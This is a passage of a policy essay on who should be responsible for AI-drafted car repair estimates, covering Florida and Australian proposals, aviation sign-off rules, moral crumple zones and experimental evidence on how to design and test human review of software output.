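These questions cover much of what HB 527 leaves out. An examiner who follows them would ask about the recommendations that reviewers rejected, and about the reviewers' competence as well as their legal authority. Version 7.0 also pairs questions with requests for documents, so examiners don't have to accept the insurer's description. But the supplement doesn't set a pass mark, and an override rate is of little use unless the examiner also knows how many recommendations were wrong.

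Its exhibits are also optional, and version 7.0 lets regulators leave out rule-based systems, deterministic algorithms and fixed formulas on the grounds that rate filings already provide enough oversight of them. That makes sense for pricing, because a rate filing explains how an insurer sets premiums, but much less sense for claims, because a rate filing wouldn't normally contain the rules for removing lines from a repair estimate. As with the deletion of "algorithm" in Florida, the software that removes a calibration from an estimate may be overlooked because it is too simple to count as AI.

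Most motor insurers buy their claims software from a few suppliers. Insurers completing the NAIC supplement are asked to identify models inside products they buy. Another NAIC group is developing a framework for companies that supply data and models, including those used in claims, and may propose a model law in 2026 or 2027. Regulators would then have more direct access to information about how a tool such as CCC's selects what to flag.

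### Federal law and state insurance rules

Federal action could override state rules of this kind. The day before the first vote on HB 527, President Trump said he would issue an executive order to stop states from regulating AI. Cassel replied that the order wouldn't block the bill, because a decades-old federal law leaves insurance regulation to the states.

That law is the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. Under it, a federal statute doesn't displace a state law regulating the business of insurance unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. An executive order also can't repeal a state statute by itself, so Cassel's reply was sound. Her argument would be weaker if Congress passed an AI law that expressly covered insurers.

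McCarran-Ferguson also protects only insurance laws. At the November hearing, the New Jersey committee discussed but didn't vote on A4981, which would require meaningful human oversight of automated employment decisions and stop employers from punishing workers for missing undisclosed targets. The bill could help an appraiser whose employer secretly scored appraisers on how often they agreed with the software. But it regulates employers in general, so McCarran-Ferguson probably wouldn't shield it from a federal AI statute.

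Congress doesn't seem to have passed any such statute. According to Mondaq in October 2026, the competing AI proposals in Congress were unlikely to advance soon. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new majority's AI plans are still unclear and that states may move faster than Congress.

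## Responsibility for repair estimates produced with AI

A code can require three different things of a person who handles an AI-drafted estimate. Reviewing it means checking it for mistakes. Approving it means letting it take effect. Being liable for it means having to pay, or facing some other penalty, if it is wrong.

A person or business can review an estimate, approve it or be liable for it without doing the other two. A trainee might review a draft estimate for a cracked bumper and notice that the radar calibration is missing, but have no power to add it. A manager might approve the draft in a batch of thirty without reading it. The business that employs them both might then be liable for an injury, although its owner never saw the estimate. Florida's HB 527 would have required insurers' staff to review and decide on denials. Australia's motor repair trade has instead proposed making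 assessors and estimators responsible for what the software produces, which could mean that they must review it, approve it or be liable for it.

### The Australian repair code

The Code Administration Committee's *Motor Vehicle Insurance and Repair Industry Code of Conduct* governs how Australian insurers and smash repairers (body shops) deal with each other, and traces its origins to a voluntary agreement of May 2006. It sets conditions that assessors and estimators must meet to be "Code Approved", so the trade already had a category of qualified people to whom it could assign responsibility for AI.

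Since February 28, 2023, every motor insurer and repairer in South Australia has had to comply with the code, including those that have not signed it, according to the South Australian Small Business Commissioner's *Fair Trading (Motor Vehicle Insurance and Repair Industry Code of Conduct) Regulations*. An unclear clause about AI could therefore become a legal duty in at least one state.

Michael Schaper, a former deputy chair of Australia's competition regulator, reviewed the code in 2023. His review, published as the Insurance Council of Australia's *2023 MVIRI Code Review Final Report*, estimated that about 4,500 repairers do this work. Frost's *AI in smash repair* reported that Schaper recommended that the code cover the use of AI. He also thought the trade needed more education about the technology and suggested that AI might one day help resolve disputes.

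Schaper raised issues for the trade to consider but did not propose a rule. One respondent to the review feared that AI was already letting insurers use "less qualified assessors" in place of skilled estimators. A commentator quoted by Insurance Business was certain that more and more assessments would become fully automatic, and called for "vigorous testing and calibration" of the software to keep them accurate. The code should specify who may sign an estimate if the danger is unskilled assessors, and what tests the software has to pass if the danger is inaccurate software.

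A draft of the new code followed in March 2025. Clause 6.3 allows insurers and repairers to use AI but keeps assessors and estimators responsible for its output. So if an insurer's assessor strikes out a calibration because the software marked it as a duplicate, the assessor can't excuse the decision to the shop by saying the computer made it.

Making someone responsible for an estimate doesn't specify how they should check it. A careful assessor might compare every draft with the manufacturer's repair procedure, while a careless one might approve everything. Both are equally responsible, and the difference shows only if someone discovers a mistake. This may be enough for pricing errors, because a shop that loses $300 on a repair will complain. A missing calibration often produces no complaint, so the careless assessor may never be held responsible for it.

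The code mainly regulates relations between insurers and repairers, and it provides three kinds of dispute resolution for them. A shop could use these to contest the deletion of a calibration from an estimate. A pedestrian hit by a car with a badly aimed radar would have to sue under the general law, and a court would ask who owed the pedestrian a duty of care and whether they had met it. The clause might help show what the trade expects of an assessor, but it wouldn't settle the case.

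Clause 6.3 is best treated as a proposal, because no announcement that the draft code was finished or brought into force seems to have appeared by late 2026. The Insurance Council of Australia's *Public consultation opens on code of conduct* (2025) said the consultation would last eight weeks, until April 29, 2025. It evidently ran over, since Libatique's *Auto industry wraps code review after broad stakeholder input* (2025) reported its formal conclusion only on July 3. The code's committee then met to consider the responses, and expected to finish the code in late 2025 and bring it into force in early 2026, according to Libatique's *Commission holds first meeting since consultation on insurance code*.

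### What repairers and insurers want

The Motor Traders' Association of New South Wales, which represents repairers, wants a qualified person to review and approve every AI estimate. This proposal is clearer than clause 6.3 because it specifies two acts that must happen before the estimate takes effect. It is also broader than HB 527, which covers only denials and reductions. A reviewer would have to review the draft estimate for the cracked bumper even if the insurer was willing to pay for every line, and might notice that the radar calibration was missing.

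Requiring a person to review AI-written estimates may not catch a missing calibration, depending on what the reviewer checks. Someone who only confirms that the listed parts match the photos has reviewed the estimate in the ordinary sense, but won't find the omission. The rule would also treat the same mistake differently depending on whether AI or an estimator made it. If an estimator writes the plan from memory and forgets the calibration, the rule doesn't require a second person to check it.

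The ASBFEO (2025), Australia's ombudsman for small and family businesses, asked the committee for more transparency and stronger human oversight when insurers and repairers use AI to assess vehicles. Most repairers are small businesses, so the ombudsman has a reason to take their side, but unlike a trade association, it doesn't depend on their membership fees.

The Victorian Automobile Chamber of Commerce (VACC), which represents repairers in Victoria, rejected the whole draft. According to *VACC REJECTS PROPOSED MOTOR VEHICLE INSURANCE CODE*, the VACC objected that the AI provisions were inadequate and could give well-resourced insurers an unfair advantage. It also wanted independent members, consumer advocates and technical experts on the committee. The committee currently has equal numbers of members from the Insurance Council and the Motor Trades Association of Australia, none of whom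 has the specific job of representing the people who ride in the repaired cars.

Everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Requiring skilled review protects work for repairers' estimators and makes it harder for insurers to cut estimates automatically. It would also cost repairers money, since many shops now draft estimates with AI and would have to review those too. Insurers benefit from fast, cheap assessments, and they also benefit if an individual assessor is responsible for the output of software the insurer chose and configured.

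Assessment firms have an interest in rules that keep assessors responsible, because those rules also preserve the need for assessors. In Insurance Business' *How could a new motor repair code impact claims?*, a representative of AAMC, which sells assessment services for commercial motor insurance, welcomed the draft's attention to AI. Such interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to judge the arguments by their content rather than by how many organisations support them.

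### VACC's dilemma

VACC objects that clause 6.3 is nearly impossible to follow without giving up the benefit of AI. It argues that an assessor who is responsible for an estimate needs good grounds for believing it is right, and can get them only by understanding how the AI reached its result or by doing the assessment again. According to VACC, assessors generally can't understand the result because the software is a trained model that even its developers can't fully explain, and repeating the assessment takes as long as writing the estimate by hand, so the software saves no time.

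People often have good grounds for trusting a tool they couldn't build or explain, so the claim that there are only two ways is the weak point. A technician who tightens a suspension bolt with a torque wrench needs to know how to use the wrench and that its calibration certificate is current, but doesn't need to understand the spring inside the wrench. A laboratory has already compared the wrench with a reference instrument and recorded how far off it is.

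However, a wrench that is accurate on one bolt is almost certain to be accurate on the next similar bolt, whereas estimating software may do well on one bumper and badly on another that looks much the same. It is unclear whether anything could do for this software what the certificate does for the wrench, but there are three main candidates.

An error rate for estimating software is useful only if the supplier gives it separately for the kinds of repair where mistakes are dangerous, and measures it again when the software changes. Suppose tests show that the software omits a needed safety operation in 2% of estimates. That average could combine 9,000 estimates for cars with no sensors near the damage, 45 of which have an omission, and 1,000 estimates for cars with sensors there, 155 of which do. For an assessor examining a cracked bumper with a radar sensor behind it, the relevant omission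 rate would be 15.5%.

An assessor who approves 500 AI-drafted estimates with a 2% omission rate should expect about ten to be wrong, but the rate doesn't identify which ten. The rate is good evidence for deciding whether to use the software at all, and for which cars. However, the insurer's or shop's management usually makes that decision. If the grounds for trusting the software are statistical, it is hard to see why the individual assessor should be the one responsible for the ten expected failures.

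Spot checks help a company monitor its software, but they give an assessor no specific reason to believe the estimate on the screen. If someone thoroughly checks one estimate in twenty, chosen at random, the checks will catch about 5% of the faulty ones and show roughly how many remain.

Links to sources are more promising, because they let the assessor check a particular estimate without redoing it. If a line in a draft estimate calls for a seat-belt inspection and links to the carmaker's procedure for that exact model, the assessor can open the page and confirm the requirement in perhaps half a minute. Finding the page unaided could take much longer.

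An ordinary link can't reveal an omission, because a line missing from the draft has no link. The software could instead start from the carmaker's procedures for the damaged parts, list every safety operation they mention, and mark each one as included or left out, with a reason. For the cracked bumper, the assessor would see "calibrate front radar: left out" on the list. Checking 12 operations at 30 seconds each would take six minutes. By CCC's figures, writing an estimate the usual way takes at least 15 minutes, so the shop would still save several minutes.

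This only works if the assessor opens the links. Even then, a link to the procedure for last year's model could mislead them, much as the dermatology physicians more often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. The list also depends on knowing which parts are damaged, so the software won't look up the procedure for replacing a bent bracket that nobody has found.

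A link to the manual cannot settle a question of judgement. The manual often doesn't cover whether to repair a shallow dent or replace the wing, so the assessor has to look at the dent, which repeats part of the software's work. But on a cosmetic panel the decision is mostly about cost, and a known error rate and occasional spot checks are enough to manage mistakes.

VACC is therefore right about an assessor who sits at a desk with the photos and the draft and has to vouch for the whole estimate. That assessor can only trust the software or start again, and starting again from the same photos wouldn't reveal the bracket. The dilemma is much weaker for an assessor who has a list of required operations, the carmaker's procedures and a report from the technician who took the car apart. The shop has to dismantle the car to repair it, so that step doesn't repeat the AI's work.

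Commercial interests matter again here, because someone has to provide the error rates and the lists. A small shop can't measure the software's reliability on its own. If 2% of drafts contain an omission, a shop that thoroughly checks 50 drafts has more than a one-in-three chance of finding none. A large insurer or a supplier has enough claims to measure the rate properly, but may not want to publish a bad result. VACC's complaint about well-resourced insurers is strongest on this point. If a code makes a small shop's estimator responsible for AI output without giving the shop access to the supplier's test results, the estimator has to make a judgement for which only others have the evidence.

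### The British code on AI in claims

Britain's claims industry produced a voluntary code in 2024. Insurance Insider's *Voluntary AI code of conduct launched by claims working group* reported that the code covers the development, implementation and use of AI in insurance claims. Its main principles are fairness, accountability and transparency, and firms and their senior staff are asked to commit to them.

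This commitment has an advantage over clause 6.3. Development and implementation include choosing the software, deciding which claims it may approve, and setting how long a reviewer gets for each one, none of which an individual assessor controls. If an insurer in Britain signs up to the code and then gives its assessors two minutes per estimate, a critic can point to a commitment that its management has broken.

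Breaking a voluntary code may have few consequences. An insurer might require its suppliers to comply through their contracts, but the code doesn't by itself give a driver a right to compensation. Insurers can also easily claim to meet general commitments. An insurer could publish a page about its use of AI and call that transparency, while its estimates continued to omit calibrations.

British financial regulation already has a stronger tool, the Senior Managers Regime, which has covered insurers since December 2018. Regulators can penalise a senior manager if the firm breaks the rules in that manager's area and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. This also makes a named person responsible, but one who can change the software, staffing and targets. If the same idea applied to repair estimates, the head of claims would have to explain why the insurer's audit rules removed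 calibrations, and the assessor who followed those rules would be a witness.

### Why a signature counts in aircraft maintenance

Aviation has the best-developed system of approval by a named person. In the US, nobody may fly an aircraft after maintenance until an authorised person has approved its return to service and someone has made the required entry in its records. In the EU, authorised certifying staff issue a certificate of release to service once they have verified that the maintenance was done properly. They act for the maintenance organisation, so it remains answerable too.

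The signature provides assurance mainly because of the rules governing it. A US mechanic must understand the manufacturer's current instructions for the specific operation before using the privileges of the certificate. Normally the mechanic must also have recent experience and have done that kind of work before. European certifying staff need regular training and at least six months of relevant experience in every two years. A mechanic who knowingly makes a false entry can lose the certificate and the right to do the job anywhere in the country.

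The requirement to understand the instructions is a useful answer to VACC. A mechanic who replaces a flight computer has to know which unit the manual calls for, how to install it and what result the test should give, but doesn't have to understand its code. The equivalent for a repair estimate is a person who can read the carmaker's procedure and tell whether the estimate follows it.

The reviewer's independence matters as well. US airlines must keep a list of maintenance tasks that could endanger the aircraft if done badly. Someone other than the person who did the work must inspect each of these tasks, and the airline must have procedures to stop production managers from overruling the inspector. An assessor whose bonus depends on low repair costs has no comparable protection.

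An accident in 1990 shows how little a signature does without such checks. A shift maintenance manager at British Airways, short of staff on a night shift, replaced the windscreen of a BAC One-Eleven himself. He chose the new bolts by comparing them with the old ones and didn't consult the parts catalogue. Of the 90 bolts, 84 were too narrow. He was fully qualified and signed for the work, and the rules at the time didn't require a second inspection of the windscreen. On June 10 it blew out in flight, and the captain was sucked halfway through the opening. He survived, and the co-pilot landed the aircraft.

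The manager had the authority, training and experience that a code might require of an estimator, and he was personally responsible. He made the mistake because he believed the bolts were right. Personal liability can discourage people from taking risks they know about, but it does much less to prevent mistakes they don't notice, which probably include most missing calibrations.

The two trades also differ in timing, because an aviation certificate comes after the work, when an inspector can test the result, while approval of an AI estimate comes before the work and sometimes before anyone has taken the bumper off. An estimator who signs at that stage can confirm that the plan is reasonable given the photos, but not that it is complete. For the cracked bumper, it would be more useful for a technician to sign at the end, confirming that the radar calibration succeeded and attaching the scan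 report. That would catch the omission whether software, an estimator or an insurer had caused it.

Copying aviation's whole inspection system would be excessive for a car repair that costs a few thousand dollars. A second inspector for every bumper would add a lot of cost, and a car that breaks down can usually stop at the roadside. But a shop could require a signature only for a few operations, such as work on structural joins, airbags, seat belts and driver-assistance sensors, and let the customer check the paint.

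### The moral crumple zone

Giving a person responsibility without these supports can produce what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a person who had little control over a highly automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

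One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control panel light showed that the system had signalled the valve to close, but not whether it had closed. The operators assumed it had closed and reduced the emergency cooling. Many accounts blamed them, although they were acting on a misleading display that someone else had designed.

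Another case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This case is less clear-cut, because the driver had been watching a video on a phone and could have been watching the road. But US accident investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

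The Uber case suggests a limit to the idea. The use of software shouldn't excuse every reviewer, since some have the time and information to find a mistake and don't bother. A fair test is whether most competent assessors would also have missed the calibration, given the same two minutes, photos and draft. If so, blaming the one who signed won't make the next repair safer. If most would have caught it, that assessor deserves some of the blame.

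Training makes assessors more likely to find mistakes, and there is a shortage of it. According to FE News' *The IMI launches white paper on workforce competence for whole-life vehicle safety* (2026), Britain's Institute of the Motor Industry argues that regulators have paid far less attention to the people who repair and calibrate cars than to how manufacturers build them. But a training certificate also makes an assessor easier to blame, because the employer can point out that the assessor had learned to check. Training may also fail to prevent mistakes. In Skitka's second flight-simulation experiment, explaining automation errors beforehand did not reduce omissions. If an insurer responds to a missed calibration with another hour of training, it may improve its legal defence more than the accuracy of its estimates.

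Authority probably matters more. An assessor who suspects hidden damage should be able to hold the estimate, ask the shop to remove the bumper, and add a calibration without a manager's permission, and to do so often without being penalised. Staff at naviHealth allegedly had no such protection. People in that position formally have authority but could lose their jobs for using it.

Indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's loss, determine who ultimately pays, and they can protect an assessor or expose one to liability. In New South Wales, the Employees Liability Act 1991 generally requires employers to indemnify employees who injure someone through a fault at work, and prevents employers from recovering the money from those employees. These protections don't cover serious and wilful misconduct. An assessor on the insurer's staff who misses a calibration is therefore unlikely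 to pay damages personally, even if the assessor is responsible under a code.

Self-employed assessors and small shop owners don't have this protection, and a contract could make their position worse. Suppose a shop has agreed to indemnify an insurer for any claim arising from a repair. The insurer's software removes the radar calibration from an estimate, the shop accepts the change, and a court later orders the insurer to pay $1 million for its part in the resulting injury. Under a broadly worded indemnity, the insurer could try to recover the full amount from the shop, even though the insurer's own software removed the calibration. A code could prevent this by barring insurers from seeking indemnity for decisions their own software or staff made.

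An indemnity can't restore an assessor's lost licence or reputation, and it doesn't prevent a prosecution. A complete indemnity could also make people careless, which is a good reason for the exception for wilful misconduct.

### Matching liability to control

Liability for a mistake in a repair estimate depends more on who could have prevented it than on whether AI produced the estimate. A missing radar calibration can have several causes, so a code that always assigns responsibility to the assessor or estimator would often assign it to the wrong person.

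| Why the calibration is missing | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The shop listed it and the insurer's software removed it under a fixed rule | The insurer, which chose the rule |
| The draft omitted it and the estimator had the procedure but didn't open it | The estimator and the shop |
| The draft omitted it and the assessor had two minutes and only photos | The manager who set the workload |
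| A software update stopped adding it for one model of car | The supplier, and the insurer once it had heard of the problem |
| The plan included it and the technician skipped it | The technician and the shop |

More than one of them may be at fault. The shop in the first row still knows that the carmaker requires the calibration, and returning the car without doing it or warning the driver could be negligent whatever the insurer paid for. In the Seebachans' case, the jury put most of the fault on the shop. Australian consumer law also requires repairers who serve consumers to use due care and skill, and a contract can't remove that duty.

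The supplier is the hardest party for an injured driver to hold liable. The driver usually has no contract with it and may not know it exists. The supplier can argue that its product only makes suggestions and that a professional was supposed to check them. Clause 6.3 might strengthen that defence, since it would record the trade's view that the assessor or estimator is responsible for the output. To protect itself, a shop or insurer could ask for a warranty that the software includes the safety operations in the carmaker's current procedures, but a small shop has little power to negotiate one.

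A separate Australian reform would put more of the responsibility on insurers. The revised General Insurance Code of Practice, which covers how insurers treat their customers, would for the first time make most of its promises part of the customer's policy. Legal 500's *A New Insurer Risk* (2026) explains that customers could then sue over a breach as they would over any other broken policy term, and that the change also creates potential liability for insurers' outside contractors. Libatique's *Insurers face legally binding Code obligations for first time* (2026) reported on October 22 that the Insurance Council had submitted the revised code to the financial regulator, ASIC.

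Under the 2020 version of the code, an insurer that selects and directly authorises a repairer accepts responsibility for the quality of the workmanship and materials. If that promise becomes part of the policy, it could matter for AI estimates even if the code never mentions AI. A driver whose insurer chose the shop could hold the insurer to the promise without finding out whether a person or a program left a calibration out of the estimate. The insurer would then have a reason to test its software and give its assessors enough time, because it would pay for mistakes by either.

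Under the revised code, home and motor claims would also be accepted automatically if the insurer made no decision within 12 months, with some exceptions. That is far too long to wait for a minor repair, but it would prevent insurers from leaving these claims in a reviewer's queue indefinitely.

Contractual rights belong to the customer. Someone who buys the car later, or a pedestrian it hits when the automatic braking fails, has no policy to enforce and would have to prove negligence. To do that, they would need to know what the software proposed, who changed it and which procedure the shop followed. A code that required insurers and shops to keep records of this for the life of the car would help an injured third party more than a clause naming the assessor as responsible.

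## How to design and test human review

Laws that require human review are usually based on the assumption that the reviewer will catch the software's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms (Green, 2021). His review of the evidence suggests that people can't do the checking these policies require, yet the policies make faulty software look acceptable. This gives agencies a false sense of security and lets them and their suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm the software causes.

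The same thing could happen in motor claims. Suppose an insurer's software omits a safety operation from 4% of estimates, and the insurer reassures its regulator that an appraiser signs every estimate. If the appraiser rarely notices an omission, the signatures help the insurer defend the software but do little to make repairs safer.

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review that justification and approve or reject it. Insurers are private companies, so a public vote on their software is unlikely, but an insurance regulator could demand the same evidence.

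### Replies to Green

Some of the evidence for Green's pessimism comes from people with little reason to check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that found none all used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine recruited online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. That is encouraging for appraisers, but expertise protects them only partly. In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. Little evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

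Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they don't expect one reviewer to do everything. An appraiser can correct a single estimate, while an engineer who watches totals across estimates might notice that the software has stopped adding calibrations for one model of car. A compliance officer could then make the supplier fix it. This kind of oversight could work even if appraisers catch few errors, but the paper doesn't test its framework.

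*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, makes the stronger claim that when general-purpose AI takes over someone's analysis, meaningful review needs the time and attention the software was supposed to save. This claim is close to VACC's dilemma and has the same weakness, because checking a list of operations against a carmaker's procedure can be much quicker than writing the estimate.

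Other recent work mostly shares Green's demand for proof. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for explicit tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need. *READY or Not* (2026) treats the reviewer's success rate as something to measure or state as an assumption.

An insurer could measure the effect of appraisers' review on cars that shops have already dismantled. Specialists would count the required safety operations missing from each draft estimate before and after an appraiser's ordinary review, and any needed operations the appraiser removed. If 4% of drafts are faulty, the insurer needs about 2,500 cars to get 100 faulty drafts. At half an hour per car, the specialists would spend 1,250 hours, which a large insurer could spare but a small repair shop could not.

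### Recording a judgement before seeing the software's

A reviewer who writes down an opinion before seeing the software's answer can't anchor that opinion on it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient a quarter of the time.

When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion and an explanation chose the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no AI. Three other designs encouraged people to think first, by making them either answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or ask for it. Across these designs, people chose correctly 27% of the time, recovering just under half of the lost accuracy, with no significant difference between the three. Over all the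 questions, including those the AI got right, people using these designs did no better than those shown explanations immediately.

The results for professionals are less impressive. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's results at once, and the others saw them only after recording their own diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its results at once agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. Judging first took no longer on average, but it didn't improve overall accuracy, which was 90% for those who judged first and 91% for the others.

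The radiologists who judged first hardly used the AI afterwards. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, even though the AI alone was more accurate than either group. This is the main drawback of having reviewers judge first, since someone who has committed to an answer may ignore good advice as well as bad.

Trials with doctors also give little reason to insist on whether reviewers see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, not a significant difference. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that doctors who had the AI's advice from the start did as well as those who judged first, and sometimes better, though the groups were small.

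Reviewers may catch more omissions if they make their own judgment before seeing the automated draft. Before opening the draft estimate for a cracked bumper, an appraiser could spend two minutes listing the safety operations the car probably needs. If the list includes "calibrate radar" and the draft doesn't, the omission is easy to see. Nobody seems to have tested this with repair estimates, and it won't help an appraiser who doesn't know the car has a radar.

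### Planting known errors

An insurer can insert drafts with known omissions among the real ones and record whether appraisers find them. Airports do this with baggage screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a system that adds pictures of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of real bags, so that screeners see threats more often, get feedback and have their performance measured.

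Adding trials with feedback is one of the few remedies that have reduced misses of rare targets in an experiment. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T. Adding 50 trials with feedback to 250 ordinary ones helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare. For about half of the students, every added trial contained a T, and for the others, half of them did.

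The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When students looked for both Ts and Os, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the planted trials. An insurer that plants only wrong-panel errors may therefore train its appraisers to notice those errors without helping them notice missing calibrations. The benefit also seemed to come from making targets appear more common, so the effect of a single week of tests would probably wear off.

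At the ratio in that experiment, planted drafts would add a fifth to the appraisers' workload, but they would measure the detection rate reasonably precisely. If appraisers find 60 of 100 planted omissions, their true detection rate for such omissions is probably between 50% and 70%. The insurer also has to correct each planted error before the estimate reaches a shop, or the test could cause an unsafe repair.

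### Second readers and minimum review times

A second reviewer can check the first reviewer's decision or judge the case without seeing that decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) notes that working separately avoids bias from the first judgement. If two appraisers each catch 30% of omissions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will catch 51%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two people looking at the same photos tend to miss the same things.

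Trials of second readers have had mixed results. The paper on probe trials cites one study in which a second reader reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it didn't. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which people checked whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority answer of five or six people 80.6% of the time. But majority voting can make misses worse when most people overlook the target, so a repair rule should let either reader's objection stop the estimate. Using two readers also doubles the cost.

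A minimum review time is meant to stop appraisers from rushing, but enforced delays have a poor record. In the paper on probe trials, making people wait before they could answer didn't eliminate the extra misses of rare targets. Splitting the picture into two parts didn't help, and neither did showing people which areas they hadn't looked at. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment came before people saw the AI's suggestion, so they could use the time to form their own view. But an appraiser who has already decided to approve a draft may spend a six-minute minimum on something else, such as email.

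Limiting the number of estimates per appraiser gives appraisers time to check each one without dictating when they can click. The cost is mainly staffing. Increasing the average check from two minutes to six would add about 670 hours of work for every 10,000 estimates.

### Authority to disagree

Formally allowing staff to overrule software has little effect if their managers don't want them to do so. EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much help each jobseeker received. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. EDPS also describes a European Commission study with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than a biased one, and they tended to put their company's interests first.

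The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An appraiser should therefore be able to add a calibration as easily as approve the draft.

Paying reviewers for accuracy can help. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), it made people follow AI advice less often and answer more accurately. But it only slightly restored their willingness to say they didn't know, which access to AI had almost eliminated. This matters for desk appraisers because "I can't tell from these photos" is often the right answer about hidden damage. The software could include a button for that answer, which would ask the shop to remove the bumper.

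No trial seems to have tested whether legal protection from retaliation makes claims reviewers more accurate. Such protection would also lead some appraisers to add unnecessary work or reject good advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians with AI scored 57.5%, the AI alone scored 77.1%, and the AI rarely led a clinician from a right answer to a wrong one. More disagreement with the AI would probably have lowered the clinicians' scores.

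### Explanations and evidence

Explanations often make a wrong answer more convincing, even though they should help a reviewer spot bad reasoning. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations did much worse than people with no AI. The EDPS describes a similar result with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, whose accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

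Jain and colleagues compared several ways to help people judge the sentences the AI was least sure about. Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations from websites worked better, raising accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly without lowering it on the others. For a disputed calibration, the equivalent would be to show the adjuster the carmaker's procedure without the software's recommendation to delete the line.

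Showing people arguments for both sides has had mixed results. When Jain and colleagues gave people two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, the arguments neither misled nor helped them. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against the options instead of defending one answer, on people choosing which law some online content broke. When the AI was wrong, people who used evaluative AI chose correctly 28 percentage points more often than people who saw conventional explanations.

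These benefits may not last. After more practice, the participants in the DeepMind study became more accurate without help, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were with no help. An insurer would need to repeat its tests as its appraisers gain experience.

### Automatic checks against manufacturer procedures

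A checklist that software draws from the carmaker's procedures would ease VACC's dilemma. Comparing the draft estimate with the checklist doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance, so it works as well on the hundredth estimate of the day as on the first. The reviewer then has a specific question to answer, such as why the draft has no radar calibration.

In an announcement carried by FenderBender for the 2026 SEMA trade show, the software company OEC described an assistant that drafts repair plans from carmakers' procedures. Every answer links to its source, and a separate check that doesn't use AI confirms each procedure before the user sees it. OEC says some shops have cut research time from 30–45 minutes to 2–5 minutes.

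These are a supplier's early results, and they measure time rather than omissions. Confirming that each procedure shown is genuine doesn't prove the list is complete. The comparison will still miss operations for damage nobody has found, and it needs current, machine-readable procedures for every make the shop repairs. But it is the only remedy here aimed directly at missing lines, so it deserves a proper trial.

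### Choosing which estimates to review

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 estimates, of which 400 omit a safety operation, and can pay for 1,000 hours of review. It could spend six minutes on every estimate or 30 minutes on each of 2,000. Assume that a six-minute check catches 30% of omissions and a 30-minute check catches 75%, because the longer check gives the appraiser time to open the carmaker's procedures. Assume also that if the insurer uses a risk score to choose the 2,000, they include 320 of the 400 faulty estimates.

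| How the insurer uses 1,000 hours | Faulty estimates caught | Reviewed but missed | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes on all 10,000 | 120 | 280 | 0 |
| 30 minutes on the 2,000 with the highest risk scores | 240 | 80 | 80 |

Selective review catches twice as many omissions in the same reviewing time. Having a second person read every estimate for six minutes would take 2,000 hours and catch at most 204 omissions if the readers' mistakes were unrelated.

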